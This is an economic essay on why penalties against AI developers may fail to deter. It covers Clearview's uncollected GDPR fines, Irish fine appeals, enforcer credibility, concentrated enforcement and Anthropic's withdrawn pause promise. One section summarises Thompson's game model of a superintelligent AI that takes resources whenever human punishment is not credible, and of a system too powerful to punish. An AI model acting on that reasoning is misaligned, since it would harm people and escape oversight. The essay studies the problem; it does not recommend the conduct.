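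Coffee thought that safety violations were easier to hide than price-fixing, the corporate crime that economists had studied most. A price-fixing scheme often involves dozens of companies, any of whose employees might talk, while a safety violation can stay inside one firm. The people responsible for a safety violation can also tell themselves that they made a reasonable judgment, which may make it hard for prosecutors to prove intent. A developer's careless safety testing fits this description fairly well.

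Still, the trap rarely applies to a company with $210 billion. If it could gain $1 billion from a violation, a large enough fine could deter it unless its chance of having to pay was below about 0.5%. For a gain of $20 billion, the threshold rises to nearly 10%, and the chance of paying for a well-hidden violation could more easily fall below that. A smaller developer with $500 million that could gain $100 million is in the trap whenever the chance is below 20%. These percentages are the chance that a violation is detected and the fine is eventually paid, so weak collection can create the trap even when investigators are good.

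Coffee also doubted that a fine on the firm would deter the people who break the rules, most of whom he thought were in lower and middle management. For example, a manager might face a 40% chance that the company gets caught if he cheats and a 50% chance of dismissal if he misses his targets. He may prefer to cheat, even though the company would rather he obeyed the law. The company could monitor him more closely and punish him itself, but it has little reason to do so if it cannot pay a large enough fine.

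### Does competition make the shortfall worse?

Friedman argues that the first company to market with a highly capable model may gain customers and capital that its rivals never recover. A developer that moves staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safer risks falling behind, even if every developer would prefer to slow down together. As an example, Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him.

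Suppose the $300 million precaution also delays a release, and the delay costs the company $500 million in expected profits, the value of a one-point better chance of winning a $50 billion market in an earlier example. The precaution now costs the company $800 million. Under strict liability, it reduces expected liability by only $500 million even for a company that could pay for the whole $100 billion accident, so that company skips it too. Society should still want the precaution to the extent that a rival earns the profits the company gives up.

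Competition can therefore cause underinvestment in safety even when developers have enough assets to pay for the harm. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) likewise describes possible race dynamics as a distortion that liability for harm may not fully correct. But competition also increases the payment needed to deter. If the precaution caused no delay, the company would take it if an accident cost $60 billion. With the delay, an accident has to cost the company $160 billion, which is more than the harm itself and more than many developers could pay. In that sense, Friedman is right that competition makes the shortfall worse.

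Competition's effect on what developers have to lose is less clear. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a model quickly has little reason to fear a fine that would bankrupt it. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, even Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. But investors have given the leading developers huge sums because they expect them to win, which gives those developers more to lose and makes them easier to deter. Competition probably weakens deterrence most among companies that are falling behind.

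Anthropic's conduct is a partial test of Friedman's argument. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making clear that the company will not do most of this alone, as the argument predicts. But a company that cared only about safety might make the same choice, because slowing down alone might achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

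When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure. He may well mean it, and $79.4 billion in new money makes a delay easier to afford. But holding back a valuable model for months while a competitor released one would be much stronger evidence against Friedman than Amodei's promise.

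## Fines that are imposed but not collected

A developer with $210 billion can afford almost any fine, but someone still has to collect it. European regulators have struggled to collect fines from very different companies. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has ignored most of its European fines, while Meta and Google have delayed paying theirs by going to court.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

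Clearview copies photographs of faces from social media and other public websites. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software returns other pictures of that person with links to the pages they came from. Regulators in four EU countries decided that collecting Europeans' faces in this way broke the GDPR, and imposed penalties totaling €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024.

| Regulator | Date | Penalty |
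|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20M |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20M |
| France | 2022 | €20M |
| France, for not showing compliance | May 2023 | €5.2M |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5M |

By April 2025, Clearview had paid nothing toward its fines, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by a Greek and an Italian newsroom. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* reports that the company still hadn't paid that October.

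The French regulator tried to escalate with a second penalty, which raised Clearview's total from €20 million to €25.2 million. The regulator had given the company two months to comply and received no evidence that it had, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines. But a larger total gives a company no more reason to worry if it doesn't expect to pay.

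Clearview stayed in business, and its database grew from about ten billion images in October 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, to what the company claimed was more than 60 billion four years later. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these images show Europeans, and its former chief executive said the company couldn't tell either, because a photo doesn't reveal a person's citizenship. American agencies keep buying access. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* describes a $63,000 subscription that the US tax authority's criminal investigators bought in March 2026, less than two years after the agency told federal auditors it had no plans to use such technology.

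### Why Greece can't collect in New York

The GDPR can apply to a company anywhere in the world if it handles Europeans' data, but the officials who collect fines have power only in their own countries. In Greece, the tax authority would normally collect a fine like Clearview's. But Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representative in the EU, which would leave the authority with nothing to seize.

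Greece and Italy had difficulty even serving their decisions on Clearview. The GDPR requires foreign companies that process Europeans' data to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. Solomon found that the Greek foreign ministry tried to serve the decision through Greece's consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Italy also tried its New York consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers eventually recommended hiring an American law firm.

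An American court could seize Clearview's money, but courts generally don't enforce another country's fines unless a treaty requires them to. Lawyers treat a fine as a matter of public law because it is an exercise of state power rather than a debt between private parties. According to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, GDPR fines might be unenforceable in the United States for this reason. The US has no treaty with countries such as Greece that would require its courts to enforce these fines. The rule concerns money owed to a state, so a European who won damages from Clearview for a personal loss might have a better chance of collecting.

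The chance of collecting the fine is therefore close to zero, however large it is. The Greek regulator seems to have understood this. Officials told Solomon that they had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, and one said, "We don't expect to get the payment." A large fine may still show how seriously a country takes a violation, but other companies may also learn from it that they can avoid paying by keeping their assets out of Europe.

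The study suggested formal agreements between regulators, and France has reportedly sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission. But this depends on whether the commission is willing to help, and the Trump administration has portrayed foreign sanctions on American technology companies as unfair.

### Appeals and a criminal complaint

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. In May 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. On 6 October 2025, a higher tribunal largely sided with the commissioner, and Clearview appealed again. The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

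UK law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argues that it only collects and organises pictures, so any monitoring is done by its clients. It says all 236 clients are police, military or other law-enforcement and security bodies, and claims that work for foreign governments falls outside the law. The Information Commissioner replies that building the database is itself monitoring. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview also argues that the deletion order would put it out of business.

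This may explain why the company appealed at all, though it ignored deletion orders from regulators elsewhere in Europe. The Court of Appeal is deciding only whether the commissioner had jurisdiction. If the commissioner wins, the case will probably return to a lower tribunal, which could still cancel the fine. Even if the fine stands, the commissioner will need an American court to collect it. The judgment could matter more to other foreign companies that do have assets in Britain.

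Clearview has behaved differently when facing an American court. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois, accepting a permanent injunction that barred it from giving private parties access to its database except as the state's biometric privacy law allows. It also set up an opt-out for Illinois residents, which it later extended to states such as California and Virginia when new laws required one.

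In Canada, Clearview argued that it could not exclude British Columbia residents. The province's highest court rejected the company's appeal in February 2026 and upheld a 2021 order requiring it to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it had, according to Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information And Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that Justice Horsman saw no reason why the company couldn't do for British Columbia what it had done for Illinois.

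Clearview's different responses in Illinois and Europe suggest that it complies when a court can punish it for refusing. The comparison is imperfect because the Illinois settlement didn't restrict the company's sales to most government agencies, so it cost Clearview less than deleting every European face would. But Clearview's compliance in Illinois undermines the claim that complying is technically impossible.

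In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets EU countries create criminal penalties for some violations, and Austria has done so. Prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that privacy regulators lack, and they can reach a manager who travels to Europe even if they can't reach the company's bank account.

Prosecutors may decline to act on a complaint. If they did charge Clearview's managers, the managers could probably avoid arrest by staying out of Europe. That would be a real restriction, but perhaps a small one, because most of their customers are American. The Dutch regulator has also looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable.

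### Paying victims with a share of the company

American courts could reach Clearview, but the company couldn't pay what it might owe. Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. At the lower rate, 100,000 successful claims would total $100 million. A mediator who had examined the company's finances said it couldn't pay a judgment even "in the tens" of millions. If it went bankrupt, several secured creditors would be paid before the victims.

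In a class action on behalf of almost everyone in the US whose face was in the database, the victims' lawyers therefore negotiated for part of the company. The settlement promised the class the value of a 23% stake, which new investment could dilute just as it would dilute the founders' shares. Clearview would pay if it listed on a stock exchange, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the class's claim to an outside buyer or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

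The company was worth an estimated $225 million in January 2024, so the stake was worth about $51.75 million. The lawyers would have received 39.1% of any proceeds from the stake, which at that value would have left about $31.5 million to divide among the people who filed claims.

All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the Clearview AI settlement, and the lawyers replaced them. Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024) reports that 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal in the trial court. The consumer group Public Citizen, which handled the objectors' appeal, argued that the settlement required victims to endorse the conduct they were suing over. Class members might also receive nothing, and Clearview didn't have to change its business.

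The trial court approved the settlement in March 2025, but a federal appeals court threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the settlement divided the money (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and people in the rest of the country one, but nobody had represented that last group separately in the negotiations. The court found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through equity or with the absence of an injunction. It sent the case back to the trial court, which will need proper evidence of what the revenue option is worth if the parties reach a similar deal.

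Equity gives victims a share of a company's future profits, which is useful when a valuable start-up has little cash. It also immediately reduces the owners' share of the business, but it does little to deter them from continuing. If another year of collecting images of faces adds $50 million to Clearview's value, the existing owners keep $38.5 million and the victims gain $11.5 million. A penalty for continuing would have to take away more than the owners gain by doing so.

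The mediator also explained that giving the victims too large a stake could scare off the investors Clearview needed to survive.

The same lack of cash would limit what Europe could collect even with a treaty. The €95.7 million in EU penalties was worth about $112 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in late 2025, which was half of Clearview's estimated value in January 2024. If American courts enforced the fines, Clearview might go bankrupt before it paid the full amount, but that would still be a far stronger deterrent than the present one.

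### Ireland's fines on appeal

Ireland's problem is different because the companies it fines have Irish subsidiaries and plenty of money. By September 2026, its Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Most of the money collected came from a €17 million fine that Meta paid in 2022. The regulator had collected little from recent fines, according to figures The Irish Times published in January.

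| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by January 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1.55B | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652M | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | over €530M | €125,000 | 0.02% |

Companies have 28 days to appeal, and an appeal blocks collection. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) counts 15 decisions, 13 of which companies challenged in court. In February 2026, WhatsApp was still appealing a €225 million fine from August 2021, and Meta a €1.2 billion fine from May 2023. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google also went to court that November, over a fine imposed less than two months earlier.

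Delay alone can make an appeal worthwhile. If Meta earns 10% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, putting off a €1.2 billion payment for one year is worth about €109 million, surely far more than a year of legal fees. But companies have appealed fines as small as €5.5 million, for which delay is worth much less. They may want to overturn the finding itself, because it could force them to change a product or help customers sue them.

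Des Hogan, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, told a parliamentary committee that his office faced "very well-resourced legal teams", according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. He thought the state should field similar teams to defend its decisions. He accepted that courts would overturn some of the fines but considered most of them defensible.

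The share collected so far, about 0.4%, is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that Google will eventually pay. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the courts uphold its €403 million fine, and that it pays after six years. At a 10% discount rate, the fine is equivalent to a certain, immediate payment of about €159 million, which is still a much larger deterrent than Clearview faces in Greece. Appeals also give wrongly fined companies a chance to clear themselves, so a government that abolished appeals would deter violations less than it hoped, for the reason Polinsky and Shavell gave about convicting the innocent.

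### Which AI developers are out of reach?

Most frontier developers probably resemble Google more than Clearview. They want European businesses to pay for their models, which gives them local customers and usually local staff. A developer with that kind of presence can delay a fine for years but can't easily ignore it. Experts who spoke to Solomon said the EU had managed to hold companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta accountable because they had an established presence there.

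A developer can put itself in Clearview's position by using Europeans' data and selling only outside Europe. Smaller companies can also register offshore or operate anonymously. PimEyes, another face-search service, is believed to be registered in Belize, and some of its competitors operate anonymously and charge in cryptocurrency. An enforcer would struggle to identify the owner of such a service, let alone find an account to seize.

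Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to classify. If the publisher also sells phones, advertising or cloud services in Europe, a regulator can seize money from those businesses. If it has no business there, a fine is as hard to collect as Clearview's. In either case, a ban works less well than it would against an online chatbot. A regulator can block access to the chatbot's servers, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

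The size of a developer's local assets relative to the fine also matters. A developer might have $200 billion in the United States and only €300 million in Europe. If it refuses to pay a €1 billion fine, a European court can seize the €300 million, but the regulator is in the same position as Greece for the remaining €700 million.

### Closing a market and penalising local users

A company may choose to pay a fine that nobody can collect by force, because it wants to keep doing business in the country. Suppose the developer with €300 million in Europe expects future profits there worth €4 billion. Leaving would mean losing both, a total of €4.3 billion, so it would rather pay the €1 billion fine. If the future profits were worth only €500 million, the company would leave rather than pay, but the violation would still cost it €800 million, mostly in lost profits.

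This is the best argument that unpaid fines can deter, but it holds only if the government can keep the company out of its market and the company values that market. It applies much better to the EU than to a small country, and much better to a developer selling subscriptions across Europe than to Clearview.

Clearview appears to have lost markets to legal pressure. It says that it has no customers in the EU, and people there seem able to reach its service only with software that disguises their location. It stopped serving Canada's federal police in 2020, after privacy commissioners began investigating. Bad publicity may have contributed as much to these losses as any penalty did. Closing a market also deters a company only to the extent that it needs that market, and Clearview kept collecting images of European and Canadian faces because a larger database is more useful to its American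 customers.

Governments can also penalise the local organisations that use a foreign system. The Dutch regulator has warned that Dutch organisations could face significant penalties for using Clearview. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue more generally that even a small country can sanction the deployers within its borders (the businesses that adapt and use AI models) without help from abroad. They also expect the deployment market to be less concentrated than the market for building models, so deployers would have less power over their regulator, and those that follow the rules would want it to act against competitors that don't.

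Penalties on deployers can put indirect pressure on a developer. Suppose 200 European companies each pay a foreign developer €1 million a year, and using its model exposes each of them to a 10% yearly chance of a €5 million fine. Each company's expected cost from fines is €500,000 a year, so it will switch unless the model is worth at least that much more to it than the best lawful alternative. If they all switch, the developer loses €200 million a year in revenue without being fined itself.

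Penalizing local deployers has limits. A hospital that uses a model can check its answers but can't retrain the model, so the penalty may fall on someone who could not have prevented the failure. A small deployer may also be unable to pay. And the approach doesn't help when there is no local deployer, as when Clearview sells a European's photograph to an American police force.

Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk from general-purpose models and that most countries would struggle to enforce their own rules against foreign developers. They propose that countries work together through international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act already gives companies that follow recognised standards a presumption of compliance. Working through standards bodies could give smaller countries more influence over the rules, but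 a developer that sells nothing in those countries would still have little reason to comply.

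## Penalties the enforcer would rather not carry out

Greece would collect its penalty from Clearview if it could reach the company's money. Other governments could carry out a penalty but would rather not, because they might lose investment, tax revenue or good relations with an ally by punishing a large developer. A developer that expects this has as little reason to fear their penalties as Clearview has to fear Greece's. A threat is credible only if whoever made it would still choose to carry it out after the violation.

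### Solving the enforcement game backwards

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this as a game between humanity and an AI system far more capable than any person. The system needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare, so it steals zinc whenever stealing serves it better than paying. If it steals, the government can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the system, for example by capping its computing power or cutting off its internet access.

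| What happens | Payoff to the AI system | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the zinc | E | their best outcome |
| It steals, the government does nothing | S | −H |
| It steals, the government punishes it | −P | −C |

The system likes unpunished theft best and punished theft least, so S > E > −P. H is the harm from not responding to the theft, and C is the burden on people of recovering the zinc and imposing the sanction.

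Thompson solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. After a theft, the government punishes only if that costs it less than doing nothing. The system can predict this, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals if it doesn't. The threat is therefore credible only if

C < H.

Suppose a theft costs people $5 billion and punishing it costs $3 billion. The system buys its zinc, and the government never spends the $3 billion. If punishing costs $8 billion instead, the system steals. Making the punishment ten times as painful for the system would not help, because P doesn't appear in the condition. It could even backfire if the harsher punishment cost the government more.

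Thompson, like Becker, accepts that some violations may be worth tolerating. But a government that judges each theft separately can lose a great deal. If each theft does $5 billion of harm and each punishment costs $8 billion to carry out, the government would ignore every theft, even though two thefts do more harm than one punishment costs. It would do better to treat a series of small violations as a single case.

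Thompson then considers a system so powerful that no government can punish it. Trying to do so only adds the cost of the attempt to the loss of the zinc, so the threat is never credible. People may still have a threat that is, if they can move some of their production to the territory of a rival system that takes less. They would actually want to carry this one out, since leaving makes them better off. Let T be what the system gets each period by taking only a moderate amount, and s what it gets once people have left. It holds back if

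δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 4, it holds back as long as δ is at least two-thirds. A more impatient system would take everything now and accept the loss of its victims.

### Applying the condition to developers

Thompson's model is about AI systems, but the same reasoning can be applied to a company that trains them. The main difference is that recovering stolen zinc undoes most of the theft, while a fine doesn't undo a cyberattack that a developer's AI system has already helped someone carry out. Punishing the developer would only add to the harm the government has already suffered, unless it also brought some new benefit. The government will therefore punish only if that benefit outweighs the added harm, for example by ending a continuing violation, raising money or discouraging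 the next violation.

Suppose a developer releases a model without a required safety test, and leaving it on the market for another year would cause $2 billion of expected harm. Ordering the company to withdraw it would cost the country $3 billion in disrupted business and lost tax, so the government doesn't issue the order. A $1 billion fine would be cheaper to impose and would bring in revenue, but the model would stay on the market.

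A developer usually can't tell exactly what punishment would cost the government. Suppose it knows that punishing would bring the government a benefit of $4 billion, and thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 billion. If the government punishes only when the benefit exceeds the cost, the developer expects it to act 40% of the time. This is the chance of execution in the formula for the expected penalty, so even if detection and judgment are certain, a $500 million fine deters the developer only as much as a certain loss of $200 million.

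The developer can also make the government less likely to carry out the penalty. If hospitals, banks and the army all come to rely on its model, withdrawing the model would hurt the government more, whether or not the developer intended this.

### What a fine on one paper mill did to the others

A government that considers only the current case ignores the effect on other companies that are watching. Punishing one violation may do more direct harm than good and still be worthwhile if it changes what those companies expect.

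In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) looked for this effect in records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills reported their own water pollution every month to one of 23 state or federal authorities. In that period the authorities imposed 24 fines for exceeding pollution limits. The average fine was $48,000, and the smallest was $500.

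After a regulator fined a mill, the probability of a violation across the whole state fell by about 64% over the next year and was still about 27% lower in the second year. The fined mill improved little more than the others in the state, with a reduction of 67% compared with 63%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward conclude that most of the deterrence came from the regulator's reputation, and that earlier studies may have seriously underestimated the effect of fines because they followed only the mill that paid.

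Whether a fine was imposed mattered much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, which suggests that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Formal notices and administrative orders without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect on anyone. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, and its effect faded quickly.

The percentages are large partly because violations were rare. The records contain 423, about two a year for each authority, so a 64% reduction typically meant one or two fewer. With only 24 fines, a few unusual cases could also have influenced the result. Authorities may have fined mills during wider crackdowns, or after unusually bad months that would have been followed by better ones anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for several differences between mills and years, and a simple comparison of years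 with and without a recent fine gave a similar figure of 62%. They also found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which would have suggested underreporting at other times.

Some of this should carry over to AI, because there are few frontier developers and their lawyers would hear of a fine on a competitor the same day. But a mill can exceed its limits in any month, while frontier developers rarely make major releases, so an AI regulator would have far fewer chances to show what it will do. A company worth $2 trillion would also learn very little from a $48,000 fine about whether the regulator would dare to impose one of $10 billion.

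### What one ignored violation costs

Shimshack and Ward also expect a regulator's reputation to weaken deterrence when it leaves violations unpunished, because the mills may lower their estimate of the risk of being penalized.

Suppose companies think a new enforcer is equally likely to be tough or soft. A tough one acts on 90% of the violations it finds and a soft one on 20%, so companies expect action 55% of the time. Then it ignores a violation that everyone knows about. A tough enforcer would do that 10% of the time and a soft one 80% of the time, so the odds that this one is tough fall from even to one in eight against. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is tough is now

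(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%,

and the expected chance of action next time is 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 20%, or about 28%.

| What companies have seen | Chance the enforcer is tough | Expected chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% |
| One violation ignored | 11% | 28% |
| Two ignored | 2% | 21% |
| One ignored, then one punished | 36% | 45% |
| One punished | 82% | 77% |

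With a fine of $100 million, a company that stands to gain $40 million from a violation complies at first because its expected penalty is $55 million. After the enforcer ignores one violation, the expected penalty drops to $28 million and the company goes ahead. Punishing the next violation raises the expected penalty to about $45 million, which is enough to deter the company again but still below the original $55 million.

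Ignoring a second violation damages an enforcer's credibility much less than ignoring the first, because companies have already mostly made up their minds about the enforcer. An enforcer therefore has the most to gain from acting in its earliest cases, when nobody knows whether it will carry out its penalties. AI regulators are in roughly that position now. But a new agency also tends to have the fewest staff and the least experience in court, and losing its first big case could weaken the reputation it was trying to build.

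The example assumes that companies learn about the enforcer only from what it does. A soft enforcer that understands the game might punish an early violation to look tough, so a clever company would infer less from the punishment. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* studies a related problem in a model where strangers decide whether to take a resource from its owner. Deterrence can often evolve if the strangers know only what the owner did last time, but it breaks down if they can learn the owner's strategy precisely.

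Developers can fairly easily tell when a government would be reluctant to punish them. Ministers make speeches about attracting AI companies, and budget documents show how much revenue the industry brings in. If developers already know that a government would lose too much by punishing them, one fine on a minor company probably won't change their minds.

### One case at a time

Even a willing enforcer may not have the staff to pursue everyone. When a regulator can handle only a few cases, a company that breaks the rules is less likely to be penalized if many others break them too. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) compares this to a classroom. In a quiet class, the teacher notices the first spitball and deals with it, so the class stays quiet. In an unruly one, she is too busy with a fight to notice, and the children learn that they can get away with throwing spitballs.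 The same class and teacher could end up in either situation, depending on how the first days went.

Kleiman gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of paying $15, an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first and knows that Bob will break the rule if Al does. So both break it, and the authorities punish one of them.

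If the authorities could punish two people, both would obey and nobody would pay a penalty. But they can get the same result when they can punish only one, by announcing that they will punish Al if both break the rule. Al then obeys, because $10 is less than a certain $15 penalty. Bob is now the only possible offender, so he would also be certain to be punished, and he obeys too. The same reasoning extends to more people.

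Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue more generally in *The dynamics of deterrence* that concentrating sanctions can tip a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance with less punishment than spreading the same effort evenly, especially if warnings come first. As the first targets comply, the enforcer can move its staff to the next. For the same reason, a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it continues long enough to tip the group.

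In a hypothetical example, five developers would each have to spend $200 million to comply with a safety rule. The fine for breaking it is $300 million, but the regulator can bring only one case a year. If all five break the rule and the regulator picks one at random, each expects to lose $60 million, less than the cost of complying, so none complies. If the regulator instead publishes the order in which it will pursue violators, the first company complies to avoid a certain $300 million fine. The second then faces the same certain fine and complies too, and so on down to the fifth.

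This fails if the company at the top of the list can't be deterred. Suppose one of the five would have to spend $400 million to comply, so it prefers to pay the fine. If the regulator puts that company first, it uses its only case on that company, and the other four can break the rule without being fined. If the regulator puts it last, the other four comply, and only that company breaks the rule and pays the fine. But the company with the most to gain from ignoring a safety rule might well be the most dangerous of the five, and a regulator would find it hard to explain publicly why it came last. Raising the maximum fine above $400 million would be better.

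A published list of companies would also invite accusations of favouritism, and perhaps lawsuits. A regulator could avoid some of this by promising to pursue whichever company violates first, because then no company would want to be first. Kleiman cited Hawaii's HOPE programme as evidence that concentrated enforcement is feasible, but four counties that later copied HOPE had disappointing results, so this evidence is weaker than it looked in 2009.

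Concentrating enforcement on one company at a time helps a government that lacks staff more than one that lacks the will to punish. If the government would back down even against the first company on its list, the remaining companies have no reason to fear a penalty. Concentration still means the government needs to be ready for only one expensive confrontation instead of five.

### What it costs a government to punish an AI company

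California shows how much a government can depend on the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. In budget projections, that money helps turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. If punishing OpenAI led investors to put 1% of such a sum elsewhere, California would lose about $3.7 billion of investment, though the state would have collected only part of that as tax.

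California sued OpenAI anyway, so this sort of dependence doesn't always prevent enforcement. The attorney general who brought the case doesn't write the state budget, and voters elect him separately from the governor. A legislature can make a threat more credible by giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear the losses from carrying it out. But such an official may also impose penalties that leave the state as a whole worse off. Filing a suit also costs much less than winning one and enforcing the judgment, so California may find the later steps harder to take.

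Rivalry with China raises a different worry, that slowing an American company would help a Chinese one. Thompson observes that both governments have a strong incentive to race to build advanced AI and are spending billions on it. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced a new safety policy in February that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth, while discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction in the US federal government. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because it was explaining why it had weakened one of its own promises. Neither source gives an example of an American agency dropping a case because of China.

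The argument from rivalry is also much stronger against some penalties than others. An order to stop training for six months could help a competitor abroad. A $1 billion fine on a company with $210 billion would hardly slow it down, so competition with China is a weaker reason not to impose one.

Harsh penalties could drive developers out of a small country whose market they don't need very much, which is one concern in the British debate about a law on frontier AI. A developer with £1 billion of future business in Britain and few assets there to seize would leave rather than pay a £1.5 billion fine. British hospitals and businesses would then lose a product they depend on. The government would do better with a fine of £900 million, which the developer would pay to keep its British business.

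Like the government's threat to punish, the company's threat to leave is credible only if carrying it out would be better for the party making it than backing down. Faced with the £900 million fine, the company may well say it will leave, but leaving would cost it £1 billion, so the government should probably impose the fine anyway. To do that, the government needs some confidence about what the British market is worth to the company, which the company knows far better.

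Countries can make leaving more expensive by acting together. If ten countries the size of Britain refused to admit a developer that owed an unpaid fine in any one of them, the developer would risk losing £10 billion. Each government would still be tempted to let the company in and enjoy its products while the others kept it out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

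Punishing a foreign company can also provoke its home government. The Trump administration already objects to European fines on American companies and could respond to one with tariffs. Suppose a €1 billion fine carries a 20% risk of tariffs that would cost European exporters €10 billion. The expected cost to exporters is €2 billion, twice the fine. These exporters, such as carmakers or winegrowers, would have had nothing to do with the violation and would probably complain to their ministers.

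The risk of a trade dispute did not stop Ireland from fining Google in the autumn of 2026. But Ireland does not have to decide whether the money is worth that risk while Google's appeal blocks collection. It may be more tempted to leave the fine uncollected once the courts have finished and collection is the only step left.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers have also promised to penalise themselves if they commit violations, so the company that has to impose the penalty is also the one directly harmed by it.

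Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this general commitment.

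Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found the capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that can't tell whether its model has reached a capability level will find it hard to justify a costly pause to its own staff, let alone persuade its competitors to pause too.

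The company also thought that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for it to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company's main argument in the new policy is about competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

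These are largely reasons why a pause would have cost more than continuing, so the original promise fails Thompson's test on Anthropic's own account. The new policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one company pauses while the rest race ahead, has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping and breaking it, which was more honest than leaving it in place until then. The withdrawal also shows that anyone who had counted on the promise since 2023 was relying on something the company could rewrite.

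Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good. The first promise is fairly credible because a company with a long lead loses little by waiting, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Keeping the second could set Anthropic back more, since the safer companies might carry on while it caught up, but they would at least have proved that the safeguards were achievable. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

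For everything else, the company now publishes goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Its board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with a separate trust. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, which at least shows that the policy is not hard to revise.

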